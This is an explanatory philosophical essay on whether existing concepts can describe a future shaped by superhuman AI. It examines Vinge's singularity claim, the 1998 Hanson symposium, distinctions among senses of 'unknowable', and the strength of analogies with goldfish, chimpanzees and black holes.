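# Can existing concepts describe the outcomes of transformative AI and radically different minds?

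## The claim that superhuman minds put the future beyond description

In discussions of artificial intelligence, the singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence emerges and our old models of the world stop working. The American mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word this meaning in a 1983 magazine column and argued for the idea at length in a 1993 essay. Writers who followed him have often concluded that we cannot describe a world run by minds far beyond ours with our existing concepts. Most of them still describe it, usually by comparing it with something familiar, such as the appearance of humans among the other animals, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. How much of the claim holds up depends on what about such a future would be impossible to describe, and why.

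Authors use the main terms loosely, so this section defines them. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition concerns only effects, so a very large number of systems, each no cleverer than a good engineer, might together satisfy it. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and that has capacities far outside the human range.

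A paradigm is the set of concepts, model examples and methods that a field or an age shares and uses to describe things. Astronomers before Copernicus, for example, took the Earth to stand still and used "planet" to mean a body that wanders against the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Ptolemy's worked solutions were their model examples, and their method was to combine circular motions until the computed positions matched the sky. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre in 1543, and as astronomers adopted his view, they came to regard "the Sun is a planet" as a mistake rather than a truism. The historian Thomas Kuhn, who made this use of "paradigm" famous, called such rival vocabularies incommensurable. Writers on the singularity sometimes use the word much more narrowly. Sandberg reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that for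 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a paradigm is a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers more powerful.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

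Vinge bases his argument about speed on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would make the new era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The process would continue because greater intelligence also speeds up the work of making more intelligent minds. Vinge took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

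The claim depends more on what drives technical progress than on how fast it happens. Vinge found the word "singularity" in a remark that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam attributed to John von Neumann, about technical progress accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He gave his reason most plainly in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, where he said that once the creative impetus no longer comes from us, the result is "in some sense unknowable". On this view, historians' and economists' ways of thinking would still apply to a future of very fast human invention.

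Vinge told the symposium that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A shorter version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models". The added word may be only a matter of style, but it weakens the claim. If only the old models must be discarded, new ones may replace them, whereas discarding all models would leave us unable to say anything about what follows.

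Vinge's evidence that the future was already becoming harder to describe came from his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans. In the 1960s the editor John W. Campbell had rejected Vinge's story about a superhumanly intelligent man with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anybody else could write it. By 1983 Vinge was advising that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

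Science fiction writers have found ways to avoid describing a future shaped by superhuman minds. In *Technological Singularity* (2013, a reprint with notes he added in 2003), Vinge refers to a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. His own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the singularity by suspending its characters in time. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), according to the SF Encyclopedia, characters who keep their essential humanity watch the transformation from outside. These workarounds are good evidence that such futures are hard to write novels about. But a novel needs characters whose motives the reader can follow and a plot that depends on particular events, and a writer who can't supply those may still be able to say a good deal about subjects such as energy use or who holds power.

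In the essay, Vinge also tried to identify which concepts would fail and which facts about humans they depend on, which is more precise than the image of the wall. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would never arrive at a human insight. Strongly superhuman minds, he thought, would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far above speech or writing, and pieces of a self could be copied and merged, with self-awareness growing or shrinking to suit the problem. He argued that the classical frame of good and evil would not fit such a world, because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected by low-bandwidth channels. But he expected that some notions of ethics would still apply, and he guessed that bandwidth might mark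 where one self ends and another begins. He was thus using ordinary English to describe the very features of posthuman life that were supposed to put it beyond description.

His statements of the conclusion vary accordingly. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In 1993 he had written that he had "only analogies to point to" for what comes a month or two afterwards, which implies that analogies can tell us something about it. In his 2003 notes, he distinguished a hard takeoff, a transition lasting a few hundred hours, from a soft one lasting decades or more than a century. He thought the soft kind was much more open to planning, which implies that it is not completely unknowable.

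### What the metaphor means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an otherwise smooth function has no usable value. The function 1/x, for example, is smooth everywhere except at x = 0, where it is undefined. The best-known singularity in physics is at the centre of a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes the surrounding space-time, but the calculated curvature grows without limit towards the centre. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there and another is needed. In his 1983 column, Vinge compared the coming intellectual transition to the centre of a black hole and called both impenetrable.

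Vinge took from physics the idea of a smooth model that works up to a point and fails there, while the world itself carries on. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. He wrote of an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no singularity; it climbs steeply but is finite at every date. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". He puts Vinge's under "prediction horizon" and has a separate entry for infinite progress, which few if any people find plausible. He also complains that the word has led readers to assume a mathematical singularity is involved and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

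One of the growth models that Sandberg reviews makes the relation between the two ideas clear. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow according to

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential and stays finite. If φ is greater than 1, X goes to infinity at a finite date. With φ = 2 and growth that starts at 5 per cent a year, the solution is X(t) = X(0)/(1 − 0.05t). Knowledge doubles in ten years, reaches twenty times its starting level in nineteen, and has no value in year twenty. Nobody should conclude that knowledge will be infinite in year twenty. Sandberg's reading is that such an equation can fit present growth well and still leave its domain of applicability later, when factors that it omits take over. Year twenty is then a date by which the equation must have stopped being true,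 and the equation gives no hint of what replaces it.

Vinge made a similar claim about our models of human affairs. The growth equation breaks down by its own arithmetic, which anyone can check, but adding a superintelligence to a model of human society causes no such mathematical breakdown. Vinge therefore needed a separate argument that these models would fail, and the singularity metaphor does not supply one.

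### The argument in premises

He never set that argument out step by step. Put together from the essay and the interviews, it runs as follows.

1. Our descriptions of societies, including future ones, rest on regularities in how human minds work and how human societies behave.
2. Minds far beyond the human range, once they drive events, would remove those regularities.
3. We could find nothing else to rest a description on, neither other regularities nor new concepts.
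4. So our descriptions of a world that such minds shape would fail.

The forecast that wages will fall as machines take over office work assumes that workers need an income, that each can hold only one or two jobs, and that training a new one takes years. If workers could be copied in an afternoon and merged again in the evening, it would no longer be clear what counted as one worker or as a wage. Premises 1 and 2 are persuasive in a case like this. But the argument also needs premise 3, which its proponents usually leave out. The history of astronomy counts against that premise, since astronomers described the planets better after they discarded Ptolemy's model.

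Premise 1 is too broad, because some descriptions do not depend on human beings at all. Sandberg points out that the volume an expanding civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, since nothing travels faster than light. If current physics is right, any growth that needs matter and energy must therefore eventually slow to a polynomial rate, whatever kind of mind is in charge. The main question for this premise is what else we can predict about minds we do not understand. The premise looks strongest when applied to experience or value, so whether we can imagine or judge the life of a radically different mind needs separate treatment.

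Support for premise 2 comes largely from comparisons with the rise of humankind, with past revolutions, or, in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, with a goldfish faced with our civilization. The premise is therefore only as strong as these comparisons. In a 1998 debate, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor used a similar comparison against the premise, noting that a butterfly's crude model of humans as a threat serves the butterfly well. Premise 3 raises two questions. The first is whether there could be thoughts that no human language can state, even with new words added. The second, which can be studied now, is whether people can learn the concepts that existing AI systems use.

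The conclusion is also weak because the word "fail" is ambiguous. A description may fail because nobody can forecast with it, because nobody could follow the true account, or because nobody can tell from it whether the outcome would be good. It can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others, so nobody can judge the argument without first settling what "unknowable" means. A description can also fail only partly. People reason every day with models they half trust and lists of possibilities they know are incomplete, and they learn from scenarios and stories they don't believe will come true. Whether those practices still work for a future like Vinge's affects how bad the failure in step 4 would be.

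### The language today

Some writers still use Vinge's vocabulary without treating the future as beyond description. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He dates the singularity to 2045 and describes it in some detail, though Sandberg classes the first book under accelerating change, a different meaning of the term from Vinge's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in his June 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He then forecast what AI would do in each of the next few years.

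The question now concerns foreseeable systems, because AI companies have begun to measure the mechanism that Vinge relied on. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. That share does not measure the pace of progress, for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of a doubling plausibly due to AI, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's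 models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met it, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR also found that human researchers remain in control of the work, so premise 2, which concerns minds that drive events themselves, is still untested.

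## What "unknowable" means in the claim

When Vinge called the world beyond the singularity "unknowable", he could have meant at least five things. That world might be:

- unpredictable, if nobody has better grounds for expecting one outcome than another;
- incomprehensible, if people could not follow an account of it even with time and help;
- inexpressible, if no sentence of a human language states what happens in it, even after speakers add new words;
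- unimaginable, if people may be able to describe it but cannot know what living in it is like;
- unevaluable, if people have no standard by which to judge now whether it would be good.

This five-way division is new, but it builds on distinctions that several authors have drawn separately. Something can be unknowable in one of these senses and not in another. Everyone understands a fair coin, but nobody can predict a single toss of it. In 2016 three computer scientists published a proof, about 200 terabytes long, that nobody can colour the whole numbers up to 7,825 with two colours under a certain rule. Every step is written down, so the proof can be expressed, and mathematicians confidently predict that any attempt at the colouring will fail, but no one could read it all in a lifetime. A person blind from birth can master optics and know when a traffic light will turn red without knowing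 what red looks like. A forecaster might be certain that workers will copy and merge themselves, and understand how it works, but still not know whether somebody dies at each merger, and so not know whether to welcome it.

Anything inexpressible is also incomprehensible, unless people can learn it without words, as they learn to ride a bicycle. But something incomprehensible can still be predictable. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, and the tables would have worked just as well if the explanation had been beyond human understanding.

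The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example in 1998 that separates several of these meanings. Suppose a future civilization arranges all the matter it can reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. Any adult can understand that aim, which takes only ordinary words to state. The physical result is harder to know because, as Bostrom pointed out, it may be hard to compute which structures contain the most pleasure. They could be a few enormous minds or trillions of tiny ones, depending on how pleasure arises from matter, which nobody has worked out. Even if the answer is hard to compute, it can still be described. An engineer who had it could list the parts and their positions, although readers might never see why that arrangement produces more pleasure than any other.

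The experiences themselves, however, might be unimaginable in the sense used here. Bostrom thought we might be unable to grasp intuitively what such extreme bliss would feel like, and he allowed that in this respect posthumans might baffle us as completely as humans baffle goldfish. He added that people could still usefully predict much of what such beings would do. For example, someone who knew the civilization's aim would expect it not to waste most of its starlight. The example is not unevaluable either, because philosophers already have standards for judging futures of this kind, though they disagree about which is right. If pleasure is the only good, this future is as good as a future can be, but if friendship and knowledge also matter, it may lack a great deal.

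So a writer who calls this civilization unknowable is right about its experiences, partly right about its physical form and wrong about its aim. The aim is given in this example, though, and predicting which aims a posthuman civilization would have is a separate problem.

### The symposium of 1998

Bostrom's example comes from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organized about Vinge's claim. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He invited 34 people, and 13 sent comments. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eight of the commentators appear again in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*,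 a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*.

Vinge noticed that the commentators most often doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had most often doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

Bostrom complained that people were using "the singularity" for three separate things: extremely fast technological progress (which he called verticality), the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. If the first two happened but people could still predict what came next, Bostrom asked, would the singularity have failed to happen, or would Vinge simply have been wrong about its nature? He considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling. He regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition, because he thought this tended to create "a mental block".

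His complaint is fair, because someone who defines the singularity as unpredictable must still show that the arrival of superintelligence would be a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) later described unpredictable consequences as a loose sense of "singularity" and reserved the core sense for the process Good described, in which machines design ever better machines.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In Nielsen's account, an event is predictable if we do not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability for Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. By that standard, Nielsen found it ridiculous to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated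 by AI, because the laws of physics, at least, rule out some possibilities.

His standard needs two corrections. First, unequal probabilities count as a prediction only if there are grounds for them, since anyone can have a hunch. Second, equal probabilities are a poor way to express ignorance, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who divides the future into "humans die out" and "humans survive" and considers them equally likely gives extinction a probability of 1/2. If she then splits survival into "humans stay in charge" and "humans live as dependants" and considers all three cases equally likely, the probability of extinction falls to 1/3, although she has learned nothing. So a person who knows nothing about the future has no well-founded probabilities, not even equal ones.

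Nielsen also conflated unpredictability with incomprehensibility. He used the name "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" for the claim that we could make no predictions once AI was dominant, so his case against unpredictability looks like a case against incomprehensibility as well. He knew that the two differ, because he had just remarked that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability. But he didn't discuss the reverse case, in which people can predict something they cannot understand.

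The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy separates the two more carefully but sets a much stricter standard for prediction. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions it will take, even when they know its final goals. Yampolskiy offers a short proof that every superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof needs an extra condition, since someone might predict a system by running a copy of it without becoming any more intelligent. It also applies only to precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. Nielsen would count many of the futures that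 Yampolskiy calls unpredictable as predictable, so the two disagree much less than their words suggest. A post in the 1998 discussion, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, distinguishes unknowability as a philosophical argument from unknowability as a cognitive fact. Yampolskiy's proof is a philosophical argument that depends mostly on a strict definition.

Sandberg later listed nine meanings of "technological singularity", but by the time of the symposium he had already distinguished three, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick summarized in his comment. In a transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable. An inflexion point is when progress along an S-shaped curve stops accelerating and begins to slow down. A prediction horizon is a date after which we cannot predict or understand much of what happens, because it gets too weird.

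Of these, only transcension makes unknowability a feature of the new beings themselves. Broderick attributed the prediction horizon to our ignorance. An inflexion point need not involve any mystery, because one equation can describe a whole S-shaped curve. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of these ideas. He thought it encouraged helplessness, and that people used it to end discussions the way religious believers appeal to the will of God.

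If the ignorance lies in the observer, what counts as unknowable depends on who is observing. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, has many possible points of entry and always stays out of reach. He thought that most people had already arrived at it, because they had no relevant model of how technology and society were developing together. The future would seem about as confusing to them as the present. Michael Lorrey went further in a mailing-list post included in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He expected people's foresight to grow with their intelligence, and concluded that they would never reach the singularity.

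Chislenko's point shows that the original claim leaves unclear for whom the future is unknowable. The claim is much easier to defend about one unaided person today than about a scientific community with a century to work on the problem. It is hardest to defend about people with enhanced minds, and Vinge did not try to defend it in that case.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge began his reply by reducing his position to two statements. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second statement is much weaker than "completely unknowable" because it only compares future progress with past progress. People might still understand a good deal of that future progress, and in that statement Vinge does not mention prediction.

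Vinge did not give up the stronger claim altogether. Hanson had argued that a mind with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds, at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only points that gave him an intuition against it. He conceded that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, which is a problem for an argument that nobody can know this. He also wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

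On that view, a superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge used Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many smaller agents. The mind would coordinate and compare vast amounts of information, mostly below awareness, and an agent at the top would make decisions based on what the lower agents sent it. That agent "might not appear to be much deeper than a human", but the whole mind would be more creative and competent than any human. Vinge thought people are already built in a similar way, since the self-aware part of us is probably a very small part of what goes on in our minds.

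If Vinge was right, the case for incomprehensibility would be considerably weaker. A deciding agent no deeper than a human could presumably give its reasons in terms people could follow, much as a chess master can say that she moved her knight to protect her king. Nobody, including the superhuman itself, might ever understand where its intuitions came from. People would then follow its decisions without knowing why they were so often right, as patients often do with an experienced doctor. But Vinge said only that this might be true, and he did not claim that every superhuman mind would have such an agent.

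Vinge attached to his reply a short scenario he had written in 1996 for the British national science fiction convention, and he introduced it, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide system of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman. The boundaries between them keep changing, the losers in a competition keep contributing what they know, and very large minds break up into smaller ones when a task requires mobility. Vinge based this picture on the familiar examples of bacteria, which swap genes so freely that they lose few of the solutions evolution has found, and corporations, which merge, split and change size. As in 1993, he described a supposedly unknowable world in plain English, so such a world would be expressible if it ever came about.

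Hanson accepted most of this. On 7 September he wrote that Vinge evidently did not literally mean "unknowable", though he "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson now thought they disagreed mainly about timing. He suggested that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants improved their technology for another billion years, we would find their world very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that the world could become that hard to envision within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

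Nine days later Vinge repeated his two statements and added that they left the form of the posthuman world completely open. He wrote that he liked speculating about it and considered some of the conflicting scenarios more likely than others. By Nielsen's standard, he was making predictions. Hanson then gave up trying to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, since Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

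On 19 September, Vinge explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the change as a horizon. But "horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, which the human mind was naturally flexible enough to accommodate, and he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. His reason depends on this comparison with animals, which Hanson and Hal Finney had both challenged.

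His other reason was that a horizon suggests a traveller who remains the same person after crossing it. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo developing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but to Vinge the change seemed too large for the word "horizon". He also thought of distributed computer systems, whose processes constantly change. If such processes reached or exceeded human power, he expected strange things to happen to the idea of a persistent self, so it was hard to see the change as "us" moving on to better things.

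This reason concerns identity and does not depend on how much anyone can know. The beings who understand the posthuman world may no longer be us, which casts doubt on the common reassurance that we will understand that world once we have grown into it. The embryo is a weak example, because it has no understanding to carry over or lose, but the worry about identity does not depend on it. If that worry is sound, enhancement may not help today's people understand the posthuman world. How much they can understand without enhancement remains an open question.

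### Two objections to the strong claim

Other writers kept the strong claim after Vinge softened his. According to a 2017 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, the future after the singularity is "a perfect blank", as mysterious to us as the world before the Big Bang. We might merge with machines and become immortal, or they might wipe us out, and we cannot tell which is more likely. Estimating probabilities requires observed data and some fixed parameters. The essay argues that we have neither, because the later world is supposed to be so different that we cannot assume any continuity with it.

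The essay moves quickly from one meaning of "unknowable", unimaginable, to another, unpredictable. In a single sentence, it calls the later world "mysterious and unimaginable" and says we have no good reason to expect anything in particular to happen there. But something unimaginable can still be partly predictable. In Bostrom's example, people could not imagine the experiences of a pleasure-maximizing civilization but could predict some of its behaviour. The requirement of fixed parameters is a better argument, but it holds only if there is no continuity.

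The essay's statement that we can be certain only of our own ignorance is about us, not about the world we are ignorant of. Similarly, someone who holds up a sealed envelope and says that nobody in the room knows what is inside is talking about the people, not the contents. A common objection to the strong claim therefore fails in its simple form, which is that the claim refutes itself by giving us knowledge of a world we supposedly know nothing about.

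The objection works better against the reason given for our ignorance. People don't know what is in the envelope because it is sealed, and they can see that it is. The essay instead bases our ignorance on how different the later world will be, which is a sweeping claim about that world. If we knew nothing about it, we could not rule out that much of it stays the same. A defender can reply that discontinuity is part of what "singularity" means, but that leaves open whether superintelligence would bring a singularity, which was Bostrom's point about definitions.

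A small calculation shows how much even a modest chance of continuity is worth. Let c be the probability that some regularity we rely on today still holds, for example that whoever controls more energy can do more. Suppose that if it holds, some outcome X has a probability of 0.9, and that if it fails, we know nothing about X, so that its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall probability of X then lies between

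0.9c and 0.9c + (1 − c).

If c is 0.3, the probability is between 0.27 and 0.97, a wide range that still excludes some answers. Only c = 0 gives the full range from 0 to 1, and anyone who sets c at 0 is claiming to know that the regularity will fail. A sceptic can refuse to give c any value, but she then needs a reason that does not depend on knowing how different the future will be.

Some people who seem to hold the strong claim actually mean something weaker. In July 1998, Hanson interpreted two members of the Extropians list, including Dan Clemmensen, as rejecting all inquiry into what follows the singularity, and he offered one of his own papers as a counterexample. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) praised the paper but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. He was asking for evidence, which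 further work could in principle provide. Transpolitica's later *What is the Singularity?* states that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions beyond anything we can now conceive, although we cannot say what they will be. This position does not refute itself, because it implies only that we cannot know the details about such beings, not that we can know nothing general about them.

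Bostrom's own objection was practical: if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because we could not anticipate how our present actions would affect that world. Philosophers call a broader version of this worry, about the distant effects of any action, cluelessness. The strong claim could be true despite this objection, since the truth might leave us without guidance. People who accepted the claim could still want to delay or prevent the singularity, if they preferred a world they know to one they cannot know. But they could not prefer one design for a superintelligence to another because of the world it would produce, so they would have no reason of that kind to give it good values.

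Transpolitica replies that a situation can be both unpredictable and urgent, and compares this one to a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has connected to a trigger. But the bomb is urgent because everybody knows what it would do if it went off. The comparison supports acting under partial uncertainty, which Bostrom never disputed.

Vinge did not behave as if the strong claim were true. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he asked whether people could guide events if they could not avoid the singularity. In 1998 Hanson asked him to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing what might come after the singularity. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, despite his intuition, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".

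## What comparisons with goldfish, black holes and past revolutions can prove

Nobody has met a superhuman mind, so people arguing about a world run by such minds compare it with familiar things. Vinge compared our position with that of a goldfish, and the singularity with a black hole. Others compare the arrival of advanced AI with the industrial revolution or the spread of electricity. These writers use comparisons as evidence as well as illustration, and comparisons used as evidence need a defence.

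### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who argues by analogy starts from known similarities between two things, the source and the target, and concludes that a further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might support life. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because he concluded so little from it, while John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about what else might matter.

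Counting likenesses cannot settle such a disagreement, because many are irrelevant. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed listing the properties of the source and the target in two columns. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect properties within a column, such as having a moon and supporting life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so that the known likenesses are relevant to the feature in question. She also required some observable likeness between source and target, and ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the source.

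Paul Bartha later relaxed these rules, partly because they exclude good analogies in mathematics. He kept two conditions. The source must have a clear link between the known likenesses and the further feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In one of his examples, we know that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and we want to know whether a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The answer depends on whether the proof for rectangles carries over to boxes, however different the shapes look. That proof uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and the same is true of three numbers. The areas of a box's three different faces have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of its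 volume, so the volume is largest when the faces are equal and the box is a cube.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. His *The Material Theory of Induction* discusses how Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow and then merge with it, as happens when dawn reaches mountain peaks on Earth. Norton argues that the inference depended on the fact that the moon's moving dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the comparison with Earth was convenient but not necessary. Galileo could equally have used a head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. Without such a fact, a strong likeness can mislead, as with the large dark areas on the moon that look like seas but contain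 no water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody yet knows the underlying fact, as with posthumans. Bartha and Norton would both still ask why the source has the feature and whether that reason applies to the target. If nobody can answer, an analogy may still show that an idea deserves investigation, but not that it is probable.

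### Goldfish, insects and chimpanzees

Goldfish do not understand humans, whose minds are far more powerful than theirs. Posthuman minds would be far more powerful than ours, so we would not understand posthumans. This argument works only if goldfish fail to understand us because our minds are so much more powerful.

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson argued instead that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. If he is right, a goldfish doesn't understand other goldfish either, so the distance between fish and human doesn't explain the failure. Humans have general language and can reason about things they have never met, including minds unlike their own. Hanson pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also questioned the idea that intelligence is a single scale on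 which each creature cannot understand those well above it, since the sciences of mind describe many separate abilities.

Hanson explains the goldfish's failure by its lack of an ability that humans have, which is a critical difference of the kind that Bartha's second condition excludes. This does not show that humans would understand posthumans. General language may not be enough to express or grasp every thought, and the goldfish comparison does not help determine whether it is.

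Hal Finney made another objection to the comparison in the first of the messages collected by Finney and colleagues. He thought that insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, but that a butterfly's instincts contain a working model of the world, because it finds flowers, avoids predators and reacts to its own hunger. He also thought that such models handle humans reasonably well at their own level of detail. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among people without any idea of what people are. Finney concluded that we might likewise get some simple things right about posthuman behaviour while missing nearly everything about posthuman thought.

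Finney's case is no better an analogy than the goldfish. Natural selection adapted lice to humans over a very long time by killing off those whose instincts failed, and no such process has adapted us to posthumans. Even then, lice's instincts did not prepare them for DDT, which armies dusted on people in the 1940s. But the case also works as a counterexample to the claim that no creature can anticipate a far superior mind. A single exception, such as the butterfly, refutes that claim even if humans do not resemble insects.

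Vinge answered that the step ahead may be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. The chimpanzee suits his purpose better than the goldfish does. Chimpanzees make tools, learn from one another and keep track of their rivals, so they can clearly think, yet they don't understand algebra or contract law. This shows that one animal can have much in common with another and still be unable to take part in most of what the other does.

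Hanson could reply that general language explains this gap too, and that humans already have such language. Vinge would then need a second threshold above us, as important as the one between apes and humans. The chimpanzee comparison is evidence only of the threshold below us. But chimpanzees have presumably never noticed that they lack grammar. If a mind cannot detect that it lacks such an ability, our sense that we can think about anything is weak evidence that we can.

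The animal comparisons give Vinge a reason to investigate whether human minds lack some capacity as important as language, but they don't show that this is probable. They also don't help measure how far beyond us a machine might be. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers has discussed a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. That description assumes a scale with equal steps, and nobody has one that covers mice, people and machines.

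Other comparisons give quite different results. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, chose the business firm. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he pointed out that a chief executive's decisions draw on more processing than any one mind could do. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity has already happened. People describe firms every day without difficulty, so his comparison makes superhuman minds look describable. But this analogy also has a critical difference, since a firm consists of people who can explain their share of the work to one another, and a posthuman mind might have no parts of that kind.

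### Black holes

The comparison with a black hole can refer to its event horizon or its centre. Nothing that crosses the horizon can send a signal back out. People who use the horizon image infer that if we can receive no news from beyond the technological singularity, we cannot know what happens there.

That inference fails for black holes themselves. General relativity describes the region inside the horizon in detail. It gives, for example, the longest time that a falling astronaut could take to get from the horizon of a non-rotating black hole to its centre:

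T = πGM/c³

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the black hole and c the speed of light. For a black hole of four million solar masses, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of our galaxy, T is about one minute. Nobody outside will ever see an astronaut run out of time. Physicists accept the figure because the theory has passed many tests elsewhere and gives no reason to expect its laws to change at the horizon.

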